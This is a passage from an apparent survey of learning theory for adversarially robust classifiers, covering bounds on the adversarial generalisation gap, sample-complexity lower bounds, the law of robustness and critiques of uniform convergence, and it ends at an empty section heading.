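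Xiao and colleagues also trained 88 VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers, to see which parts of the bound track the adversarial gap. The attacker used PGD and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The table gives their results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Test condition | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no attack | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
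| Ordinary | attack | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Adversarial | no attack | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | attack | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

The gap in the second row is zero only because the attack always succeeds, on both training and test images. Across architectures, and on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adversarial training produced networks with a larger product of Frobenius norms than ordinary training. It also produced smaller margins. Both differences increase the ratio of the product to the margin, which appears in the bound.

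Xiao and colleagues use this ratio to explain why the gap without an attack is 26 points after adversarial training and 10 points after ordinary training. They attribute the further rise to 59 points under attack to the factors in the adversarial bound that do not depend on training. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is weak because the 26-point and 59-point gaps are for the same network with the same weights. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, replacing $X$ with $X+\varepsilon$ raises the bound by only 3%. Nearly all of the remaining difference between the ordinary and adversarial bounds comes from a dependence on the width $h$ that may be an artefact of the proof.

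Experiments with weight decay partly support the link between norms and the gap. Adding weight decay to adversarial training reduced both the product of norms and the adversarial gap. But stronger weight decay made the networks fit the training data less well, and at a value of 0.009 they learned nothing, with training and test errors of 90%. Even the smallest weight norm under adversarial training was about three times that of an ordinarily trained network. Xiao and colleagues suspect that networks with small norms cannot fit attacked training images, but they did not test this at scale.

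More training data improved robust accuracy much less than ordinary accuracy. When the number of CIFAR-100 training images rose from 10,000 to 50,000, the ordinary accuracy of VGG-16 rose from 26% to 63%, while the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG-16 rose only from 12% to 19%.

### Concave certificates

Chu instead bounds only what the attack adds to the ordinary complexity. For a training example $z$, let $\Delta_f(z,t)$ be the largest increase in the loss of $f$ from moving $z$ a distance of at most $t$, and let $\Delta_f^{\max}(t)$ be the largest such increase over all training examples. The concave certificate is the value at $t=\varepsilon$ of the smallest concave function that lies on or above $\Delta_f^{\max}$. Chu proves that the robust loss over a $W_1$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ exceeds the training loss by at most this certificate.

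Suppose that every training example has a loss of 0 at distances below 0.5 and a loss of 1 from there on. The lowest concave curve above this loss rises in a straight line from 0 at $t=0$ to 1 at $t=0.5$. Its height at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 0.2, which is exactly the worst-case average loss, because an adversary with an average budget of 0.1 can move a fifth of the points by 0.5. A bound based on the Lipschitz constant is infinite because the loss jumps.

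Finding $\Delta_f^{\max}$ exactly for a deep network is usually impractical, so Chu derives an upper bound for each type of layer and combines them. For a saturating activation such as tanh, this bound levels off as the perturbation grows, while a Lipschitz bound keeps rising. In one test, a small tanh network predicted the travel time to the city centre for 1,000 locations in the Madrid road network. The combined bound was always below the Lipschitz bound, and it was steadier during training than a gradient-based estimate, which is not a true upper bound.

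For the complexity of a class, the argument is short. The adversarial loss of $f$ at $z$ is its ordinary loss plus $\Delta_f(z,\varepsilon)$. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the two complexities differ by at most the complexity of the functions $\Delta_f(\cdot,\varepsilon)$. Replacing all the random signs with $+1$ gives

$$\big|\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\text{adversarial})-\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\text{ordinary})\big|\ \le\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_f(z_i,\varepsilon)\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\,\prod_{k=1}^D\|A_k\|,$$

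where the last step is for networks whose activations and loss do not magnify differences. Here $\|A_k\|$ is the most that layer $k$ can stretch a vector, measured in the attacker's norm. Neither the width, the depth nor the diameter of the data appears explicitly.

This bound leaves out the ordinary complexity. Adding Golowich and colleagues' bound on the ordinary complexity gives a bound on the full adversarial complexity that does not depend on width. For 18 layers with Frobenius norms of 1, inputs of length 1, 50,000 examples and a Euclidean attack of length 0.05, the total is $0.027+0.05=0.077$. The bound of Xiao and colleagues falls below 0.077 only with about a million examples per weight.

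The main weakness is that the second term, 0.05, does not shrink as the sample grows. Chu lets $\varepsilon$ fall like $n^{-1/d}$, as it would for the smallest Wasserstein ball that contains the true distribution, but an attacker's strength does not depend on the sample size. Even at that rate, Chu gets a factor of 0.998 for a network the size of GPT-3 and a billion examples, compared with 8.13 in the earlier bounds. This is still too large to be useful for a loss between 0 and 1, unless the product of norms is well below 1.

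The product of norms also remains a problem, even with the tighter middle expression. The attack on the ordinary VGG-19 in the table raised its training error from 0% to 100%, so for a loss that counts mistakes, the average of $\Delta_f$ for that network is 1. The bound is therefore trivial for any class that contains this network.

Keeping the random signs would give a smaller bound. For a linear classifier, the attack lowers the margin by the same amount at every training point, so the signs average to about $1/\sqrt n$, and Chu recovers the upper bound of Yin and colleagues exactly. In a deep network, the effect of an attack differs from point to point, so bounding the complexity of $\Delta_f$ is about as hard as the original problem.

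Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with single-step attacks, varying the number of layers from two to six and the width of the fully connected layer, with ten runs for each setting. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply in deeper or wider networks. This agrees with the form of the bound, but the experiments measured only trained networks, while the complexity depends on the worst network in the class. The single-step attacks may also have missed the worst perturbations.

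In a third experiment, the gap was larger for images with 196 pixels than for those with 3,136, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found for linear classifiers. Chu takes this as evidence that the number of pixels adds no separate penalty. However, Yin and colleagues prove with a lower bound that it does for linear classifiers under a per-pixel attack and a Euclidean limit on the weights.

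## Lower bounds: what robust learning must pay for

Yin and colleagues' lower bound on adversarial Rademacher complexity concerns the worst classifier in a class, which a good training method might avoid. Stronger results apply either to every training method or to every network that fits the data. As long as their assumptions hold, a better proof cannot remove these limits.

### One example or the square root of d

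Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $x=y\theta+\sigma g$, where $g$ is standard Gaussian noise. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has magnitude about 1. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so the noise in any single coordinate can be much larger than the signal.

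One example is still enough for a low ordinary error. On a new example, the margin of the linear classifier with weights $w=yx$, scaled to length 1, has a mean of about $\sqrt d/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is about $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$, which does not shrink as $d$ grows if $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ again lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt d$ because the noise spreads the weights over all coordinates. If the learner averages $yx$ over $n$ examples, the mean margin rises to about $\sqrt d/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$. The mean margin exceeds this reduction only when $n$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ at the highest noise level.

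The table applies these formulas with $\varepsilon=0.5$ to inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a $224\times224$ colour photograph.

| Coordinates | $\sigma$ | Ordinary error, one example | Robust error, one example | Examples for 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4 | 0.04% | 98.5% | 8 |
| 150,528 | 10.7 | 0.04% | nearly 100% | 32 |

To show that no other learner can do much better, Schmidt and colleagues draw $\theta$ from a standard Gaussian. Given the training data, new positive examples are Gaussian around some vector $\mu$, and new negative examples are Gaussian around $-\mu$ with the same spread. If no coordinate of $\mu$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $\mu$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time.

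A typical coordinate of $\mu$ has size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of the $d$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that. The attack therefore succeeds whenever $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022), Bhagoji and colleagues later proved a tight bound and extended the result to other kinds of attack.

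The theorem is about growth with $d$, and it rules out very little at realistic sizes. In the first row of the table it does not rule out learning from a single example, and in the second it rules out learning from one example but not from two.

The attacker in the proof makes the same change to every example of a class, and this change does not depend on the classifier. The lower bound therefore also holds for a distribution shift that moves $\theta$ by up to $\varepsilon$ per coordinate.

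### How much depends on the Gaussian

Schmidt and colleagues show that a small change to the data can remove the need for extra examples. In their second model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for low ordinary error, and linear classifiers again need about $\sqrt d$ examples to be robust, up to a logarithmic factor. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any attack with $\varepsilon<1$, so it needs only one example to be robust.

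On MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed for robust accuracy. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off at a much smaller sample size than robust accuracy did.

The lower bound also assumes that the learner knows nothing about $\theta$. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a method that works only for the patterns found in real images could need less data. Real images may also be less noisy than the model's data. But more data can lower a robust model's accuracy on unaltered test images, according to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020).

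### The VC dimension of linear classifiers does not grow

Schmidt and colleagues left open whether an attack raises the number of examples needed to learn a linear classifier for arbitrary distributions. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, proved that the VC dimension of linear classifiers stays at $d+1$ under attacks bounded in any of the usual norms.

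The upper limit has a short proof. Take $d+2$ labelled inputs, and scale each classifier so that the attack lowers its margin by exactly $\varepsilon$. The classifier then withstands the attack on example $i$ if its margin $m_i=y_i(\langle w,x_i\rangle+b)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Since $w$ and $b$ have only $d+1$ coordinates between them, there are fixed numbers $a_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_i a_im_i=0$ for every classifier. Choose their signs so that $\sum_i a_i\ge0$. Then

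$$\sum_i a_i(m_i-\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\sum_i a_i\le0 .$$

If a classifier were right on exactly the examples with $a_i>0$, no term on the left would be negative and at least one would be positive. That pattern of successes is therefore impossible, so no set of $d+2$ examples allows every pattern.

This is consistent with the Gaussian example. Learning a linear classifier under the worst possible distribution takes on the order of $d$ examples even without an attacker, which is more than $\sqrt d$. The Gaussian clouds are an easy distribution, and the attack makes them harder to learn. For other classes, Cullina and colleagues show that an attack can make the VC dimension arbitrarily larger or smaller.

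### When the learner has to leave the class

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, give an extreme case of the increase. They take $m$ inputs, so far apart that the attacker cannot move any two of them to the same point, and define one classifier for each subset of these inputs. For each input in its subset, the classifier outputs $-1$ at a single point within the attacker's reach of that input. It outputs $+1$ everywhere else. No two classifiers output $-1$ at the same point.

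Without an attacker, this class has a VC dimension of at most 1. If two points are blind spots of the same classifier, every classifier gives them the same label. Otherwise, no classifier labels both $-1$. When all $m$ inputs have the label $+1$ and an attacker can perturb them, each classifier fails on exactly the inputs in its subset. Every pattern of mistakes therefore occurs, and the adversarial losses have a VC dimension of at least $m$. An ordinary VC dimension of 1 therefore does not bound the adversarial generalisation gap.

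Choosing more carefully within the class does not always help. Take $3m$ inputs and keep only the classifiers with blind spots near exactly $m$ of them. Suppose the data come only from the $2m$ inputs where one particular classifier is safe. After $m$ examples, the learner has seen at most half of these inputs and cannot tell the rest from the $m$ that never occur. It must still choose a classifier with $m$ blind spots. On average, at least half of the blind spots near unseen inputs will be near inputs that do occur, so the adversarial error is about 25% or more. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for all $m$ into a single class whose VC dimension is still at most 1. No learner restricted to this class can learn it robustly.

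A majority vote solves this example at once. Because no two classifiers share a blind spot, any three of them together answer $+1$ everywhere, but their vote is not a member of the class. Montasser and colleagues prove that voting works for every class with a finite VC dimension $v$:

1. They train classifiers robustly on many small subsets of the data, each with about $v$ examples.
2. Boosting, which repeatedly concentrates on the cases that earlier classifiers got wrong, selects a sequence of them. At every position the attacker can reach from a training input, at least five ninths of the sequence are right.
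3. A random selection from the sequence keeps the majority right with only about $v^*$ classifiers, where $v^*$ is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged.

The vote depends on only about $vv^*$ training examples, so the other examples act as a test set. A union bound over the possible choices of those examples completes the proof. If some model in the class is perfectly robust, reaching an adversarial error of $\epsilon$ takes about $vv^*/\epsilon$ examples, up to logarithms. For linear classifiers $v^*$ is of the same order as $v$, but in general it is known only to be below $2^{v+1}$. With $v=10$, $vv^*$ could be about 20,000.

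When each input has at most $k$ perturbed versions, the number of examples that a variant of the method needs grows like $\log k$, up to smaller factors, instead of the $k\log k$ of Attias and colleagues. For the CIFAR-10 example in the previous section, $\log k$ is about 8,700. The bound still includes the factor $v$, so it still depends on the size of the network.

Montasser and colleagues conclude that uniform convergence is sometimes the wrong tool for robust learning. Their example does not contradict the uniform bounds obtained by covering the data space, because its inputs are so far apart that each needs its own ball. A space that holds $3m$ such inputs has a covering number of at least $3m$ at the attacker's radius, and extending the counterexample to all sample sizes requires an unbounded space.

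### The law of robustness

The results so far count examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, count weights instead. Suppose that the labels lie between $-1$ and $1$ and contain noise of average variance $\nu>0$, so that no function can have a true squared loss below $\nu$. If a network with $p$ weights brings its training loss down to $\nu-\kappa$, it has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every such network $f$ in the class then has a Lipschitz constant of at least

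$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt\nu}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Fitting noisy data with about $n$ weights forces a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt d$, and fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$ weights.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that every function with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ stays within about $\Lambda/\sqrt d$ of its average on nearly all inputs. This holds for points on a sphere, suitably scaled Gaussian data and mixtures of a moderate number of such distributions. There is therefore at least one label, $+1$ or $-1$, that such a function comes close to with probability only about $e^{-d/\Lambda^2}$. The chance that one fixed function fits $n$ random labels is then about $e^{-nd/\Lambda^2}$. For $N$ functions, the union bound multiplies this by $N$. A grid over $p$ bounded weights has $\log N\approx p$, up to a logarithmic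 factor, so a fit is very unlikely unless $\Lambda^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

The law follows from a uniform generalisation bound, because a network that fits noise has a gap of at least $\kappa$, while functions with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ have a gap of at most about $\Lambda\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, or $1/\sqrt n$ if that is larger. For ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with $\Lambda=1$, $\Lambda\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ is 0.27, compared with 15 for $\sqrt{p/n}$. It rises to 2.9 if $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of 26 instead of the number of coordinates, and real networks can have a $\Lambda$ much larger than 1.

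The law makes bounds without a parameter count more valuable. At $p=nd$, the usual $\sqrt{p/n}$ term equals $\sqrt d$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10, so parameter counting gives no useful bound for the networks large enough to fit noise smoothly. Bounds based on VC dimension have the same problem. Bubeck and Sellke cite an earlier proof that the VC dimension must be at least of order $nd$ for any class that can robustly fit arbitrary labels on every well-separated set of $n$ inputs.

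### What the assumptions do

A class with $nd$ weights can reach the limit, but the example that proves this also shows that size is not enough for generalisation. The example is a sum of smooth bumps of radius 1, one centred at each training input with height $y_i$, so $n(d+1)$ numbers describe the function. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are more than 1 apart, so each bump is zero at the other training inputs, and the sum fits every label with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Nearly all new inputs are also more than 1 away from the training data, so the function outputs zero there.

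The law of robustness assumes label noise and a limit on the size of the weights. Without label noise, a small and smooth function might fit the data perfectly. Without the limit on weights, some three-layer networks violate the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that two-layer networks need no such limit if their activation is piecewise linear, as ReLU is. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for $m$ hidden units is $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to one logarithmic factor, as Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured. Each ReLU unit creates a kink along a hyperplane, and kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. In a function with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, no kink can change the slope by more than $2\Lambda$. Any such network therefore equals one with limited weights, however large its original weights are.

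Without isoperimetry, the law loses its factor of $d$. For arbitrary bounded data, Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\kappa\sqrt{n/p}$. They also prove a lower bound of order $\kappa n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of weights, because $n$ points in a bounded region cannot all be far apart. With 50,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is 224 in two dimensions but barely above 1 for CIFAR-10.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the assumptions in other ways while keeping the rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$. It allows heavier tails than a Gaussian's and training data that form a Markov chain, in which each input depends on the one before. Peter also gives explicit constants, which are large. Two random inputs on a unit sphere are about 1.4 apart, so opposite labels of $+1$ and $-1$ require a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4. At the size of CIFAR-10, the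 theorem's lower bound exceeds this value only for classes with fewer than 75 weights. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, but for now the law predicts how the required Lipschitz constant scales without giving usable values for it.

Bubeck and Sellke apply the scaling to real data in a discussion they call highly speculative. For MNIST, effective dimensions between 15 and 150 give $nd$ between about one and ten million. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 weights and reached 95% at three million. For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, they estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion weights, well above the number in robust networks of the time. The law covers only networks that fit noise, so stopping training at the noise level avoids it, but distilling a large network into a small one does not.

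### Classifiers and their distance from the boundary

A Lipschitz constant is not very informative for a classifier, because it depends on the scale of the scores. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a finite class, $p$ now denotes the logarithm of the number of classifiers. If $p\ge n$ and every classifier in the class has a true error of at least some fixed amount, any classifier that fits the training data has a stability of at most order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. A stability of order 1 therefore requires $p\approx nd$, as in the original law. This bound assumes mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions. Without them, the bound is $p/(n\sqrt d)$, which would allow the same stability at $p\approx n\sqrt d$.

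On isoperimetric data, however, no useful classifier has a stability of order 1, because nearly all inputs lie within about $1/\sqrt d$ of any region that contains a sizeable share of them. With 3,072 coordinates and inputs of length 1, a classifier of any size that puts at least a tenth of the inputs in each class has a stability below 0.09. A classifier can have high stability only if it is almost constant, for example if it outputs $-1$ only at the training inputs with that label. Von Berg and colleagues say the theorem extends to mixtures, where it is more informative because the classes can lie far apart.

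A similar law provably holds for infinite classes, with a measure based on the margins of the network's scores. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures rose with the network's width and followed test accuracy, while measures based on weight norms were mostly uninformative.

### From the law to robust generalisation

Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between their law and the robust test loss a fantastic open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards it. If an attacker can move an input by at most $\varepsilon$, the output of a function with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ changes by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$. A network with a training loss of at most $\nu-\kappa$ therefore has an adversarial training loss of at most $(\sqrt{\nu-\kappa}+\Lambda\varepsilon)^2$. Its true adversarial loss is at least $\nu$, so

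$$\text{adversarial gap}\ \ge\ \nu-\big(\sqrt{\nu-\kappa}+\Lambda\varepsilon\big)^2 .$$

For a perfect fit to random labels with $\nu=1$ and $\Lambda\varepsilon=0.5$, the gap is at least 0.75. The guaranteed gap is larger for smoother networks because smoothness protects the memorised labels from attack, which makes the adversarial training loss low and misleading. So a network that satisfies the law by being large and smooth can have a very large adversarial gap.

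More and colleagues also compare the complexities of the ordinary and adversarial losses. If a function has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, then its highest and lowest values within the attacker's reach, as functions of the input, also have Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$. The adversarial squared loss is the larger of the two corresponding ordinary losses, so for the class of *all* such functions an attack at most doubles the bound on the complexity. The required Lipschitz constant stays of order $n^{1/d}$. For functions with small losses, the complexity bound also depends on the attack radius. These results connect robust generalisation to the law of Wu and colleagues, which does not involve the number of weights $p$. The role of $p$, which makes the law of Bubeck and Sellke interesting for deep learning, is still unexplained.

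### Wide networks that fit everything

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study networks so wide that training barely changes each weight and the network behaves like a kernel method. The task is to estimate a function with $s$ derivatives in $d$ dimensions from noisy data. An attacker moves the test input by up to $\varepsilon$, and the loss compares the prediction there with the true value at the original input. The lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve is of order

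$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

The second term is the usual error from learning from $n$ examples. The first is the error caused by the attack, which even the true function has because its value changes between the two inputs. The two errors add, so an attack does not slow down learning in this setting. It did in the Gaussian example, because the attack there hid the differences that the learner needed to detect.

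Wide networks reach this optimal rate if training stops at the right time. If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the adversarial error grows without limit as the sample grows, and Hou and colleagues show that this can happen even when the ordinary error goes to zero. Their networks can be arbitrarily wide, so having many more than $nd$ weights does not make a network robust. This is compatible with the law, which gives only a necessary condition. It also agrees with the bound of Wu and colleagues. In a fixed dimension, the training inputs get closer together as $n$ grows, so any function that fits the noisy labels must get steeper.

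Results for high-dimensional data are more mixed. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. Random-feature models, which train only the last layer, stay fragile at every size, whereas some networks in the kernel regime become robust once $p$ reaches about $nd$.

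## How large the bounds are for trained networks

The table collects the main bounds for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The last two rows are PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial losses, from *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024). The values for Bartlett and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Mustafa and colleagues come from trained networks. The other values are simple calculations for a network with 18 layers and 11.2 million weights.

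| Bound | What it depends on | Rate in $n$ | Value for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | weights, depth | $1/\sqrt n$ | 63 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | spectral norms, margin | $1/\sqrt n$ | 12,557 (two layers, 4,000 images) |
| Golowich and colleagues | Frobenius norms, depth | $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.027 if every norm is 1; 7,000 if every norm is 2 |
| Wasserstein ball containing $P$ | data dimension | $n^{-1/d}$ | at least 90% error |
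| HR loss, *Certified Robust Neural Networks* | covering number of the data space | $1/n$ for the radius $r$ | 100% error |
| Zeng and Lam, MMD | kernel norm of the best model's loss | $1/\sqrt n$ | infinite if the loss counts mistakes |
| Le and Malick, Wasserstein | entropy of the class, about $\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | budget of at least 760, where no move costs more than 1 |
| Duchi and Namkoong, $k=2$ | weights, size of the ball | $1/\sqrt n$ | 29,000 |
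| Xiao and colleagues, adversarial | weights, Frobenius norms, margin | $1/\sqrt n$ | over $10^9$ (VGG) |
| Chu, adversarial | product of norms | constant for a fixed attack | trivial if the class contains an ordinarily trained VGG-19 |
| Xiao, Sun and Luo, adversarial | norms, depth, width, margin | $1/\sqrt n$ | about 30 at best |
| Mustafa and colleagues, adversarial | distance the weights moved | $1/\sqrt n$ | below 1, for a randomised network |

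Only two of these values are below 1, and the value of 0.027 assumes unrealistically small norms. Ledent and colleagues point out that if each of a network's $D$ layers has rank $r$ and all its nonzero singular values equal 1, Golowich and colleagues' bound requires on the order of $r^D$ examples, which is $10^{18}$ for 18 layers of rank 10.

### Norms that grow with the data

The rates in the table assume that the norms stay constant as the sample grows, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the norms change. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on different numbers of MNIST images, and stopped training each network once it classified 99% of its training images with a margin of at least 10.

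As the number $n$ of training images grew, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. The product of the spectral norms, however, grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. As a result, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data divided the test error by about 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by about 4.8 or more. These networks took a gradient step after every image, and the bounds scaled better with $n$ when the batches were larger. Parameter counting avoids this growth because the number of weights does not depend on the data.

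### A good classifier with a vacuous uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter construct an example in which uniform bounds fail even when the class is restricted to the models that training produces.

Each input has two parts. The signal is $x_1=2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise $x_2$ is Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, with $D$ much larger than $n$, and has length about $\sqrt{32}$. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step per example, which gives

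$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The noise weights $w_2$ contain a copy of every training example's noise. They hardly affect new examples, because independent random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

| Example | Signal's share of the margin | Noise's share | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
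| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

With $D=1{,}000n$, the noise's contribution to the classifier's output on a new example has a standard deviation of about 1, so the true error is about 0.004%. The training error is zero, but if we reverse the noise in every training example, the classifier gets all of them wrong.

Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed sample $S'$ is exactly as likely as the original sample $S$. A uniform bound may fail on a small fraction $\delta$ of samples, but on the rest it must hold for every classifier. If $\delta\le1/4$, the bound must hold on both $S$ and $S'$ at least half the time. It must then cover the classifier trained on $S$ when the sample is $S'$. That classifier has an error of 100% on $S'$ and a true error near zero, so any limit on the absolute difference between the two errors must be close to 1. This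 remains true even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces and whose true error is tiny, and even if each classifier can have a different limit.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The two classes were points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the network had two layers and 100,000 hidden ReLU units. Its test error fell like $1/\sqrt n$. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample was again as likely as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple boundary with many tiny distortions around the training points. Their results do not rule out useful uniform bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

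### Two replies

The first reply is that the example concerns the wrong direction of error. On $S'$ the training loss is far above the true loss, while a certificate fails only when the training loss is too far below it. If every classifier in the class has a true error of at most $\epsilon$, then $L(f)-\hat L_n(f)\le\epsilon$ holds automatically. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but say that existing techniques limit the difference in both directions. Rademacher complexity is one such technique, and here it must be close to $1/2$, which makes the standard bound vacuous. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, are nearly vacuous here.

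Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler model $g$ that behaves like the trained model $\hat f$:

$$\mathbb E\big[L(\hat f)-\hat L_n(\hat f)\big]=\mathbb E\big[L(\hat f)-L(g)\big]+\mathbb E\big[L(g)-\hat L_n(g)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\hat L_n(g)-\hat L_n(\hat f)\big].$$

In the linear example, let $g$ be the classifier with $w_2$ set to zero. It makes no mistakes on training data or new data, so all three terms are tiny. A uniform bound controls the middle term, but the first term needs a separate calculation showing that $w_2$ rarely matters. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered the same simplified classifier and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original generalises.

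Negrea and colleagues also study linear regression with more coefficients than examples. Here $g$ is the predictor that training would produce if the labels had no noise. They prove that if a class contains the trained predictor with probability above $2/3$, the class's two-sided uniform gap cannot converge to 1.5 times the noise variance or less. Under suitable conditions on the data, the trained predictor's own gap tends to the noise variance. The surrogate $g$ gives a bound close to that value, but it requires labels without noise, so it can explain generalisation in a theoretical model but cannot certify a network in use.

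### What the example means for robust losses

The theorem does not apply to the HR guarantee or the other coverage arguments, because they require only that the robust training loss is at least the true loss, and it may be far higher. For example, the classifier trained on $S$ has a robust training loss of 100% on $S'$, which is a valid upper bound on its tiny true error.

In this example, the bound is valid but useless. The full weight vector has length about $6\sqrt n$, so an attacker can cancel a training margin of 36 by moving the input a distance of $6/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples, that distance is 0.06, about 1% of the input's length. New inputs lie about 8 away from the training inputs, so any ambiguity set large enough to move training inputs to new ones gives a robust training error of 100%.

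The smaller Wasserstein balls give bounds that are only a little better. The error in the sample mean of $yx_2$ has length about $5.7/\sqrt n$, and a $W_1$ ball of that radius lets the adversary turn 94% of the training points into mistakes. The robust loss is high because this classifier is fragile, but the fragility has almost no effect on its ordinary error. A robust certificate can be good only if the network is robust at the scale of the ambiguity set.

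Rademacher complexity bounds on the gap between true and training *adversarial* loss limit that gap in both directions, so they can have the same problem as bounds for ordinary losses.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a network whose weights are drawn at random. The user fixes a distribution $Q_0$ over the weights before seeing the data, and training then produces another distribution $Q$. Write $L(Q)$ and $\hat L_n(Q)$ for the true and training error rates, averaged over networks drawn from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

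$$L(Q)\le\max\Big\{p:\ \mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_n(Q),p\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q_0)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}\Big\}.$$

This is the formula for the HR loss of an error-counting classifier with $\alpha=0$, except that the radius depends on how far the weights moved instead of the covering number of the data space.

Suppose that $Q_0$ and $Q$ are Gaussians centred on the initial weights $w_0$ and the trained weights $w$, with standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q_0)=\|w-w_0\|^2/(2s^2)$, which does not contain the number of weights. If $s=0.01$ and the weights moved a distance of 1, the divergence is 5,000. With 50,000 examples, a training error of 5% and 95% confidence, the true error is then at most 21%. But the size of the network still matters, because the training error must stay at 5% when random noise is added to every weight. For 11.2 million weights, this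 noise has a total length of about 33, or 33 times the distance the weights moved in training.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, searched for a $Q$ that makes such a bound small. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for random networks with millions of weights, at least ten times the number of training examples. They note that on MNIST a first layer with 72 hidden units is enough to make VC bounds vacuous. The Rademacher bounds they tried were also vacuous for networks trained in the usual way.

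### From random networks to the trained one

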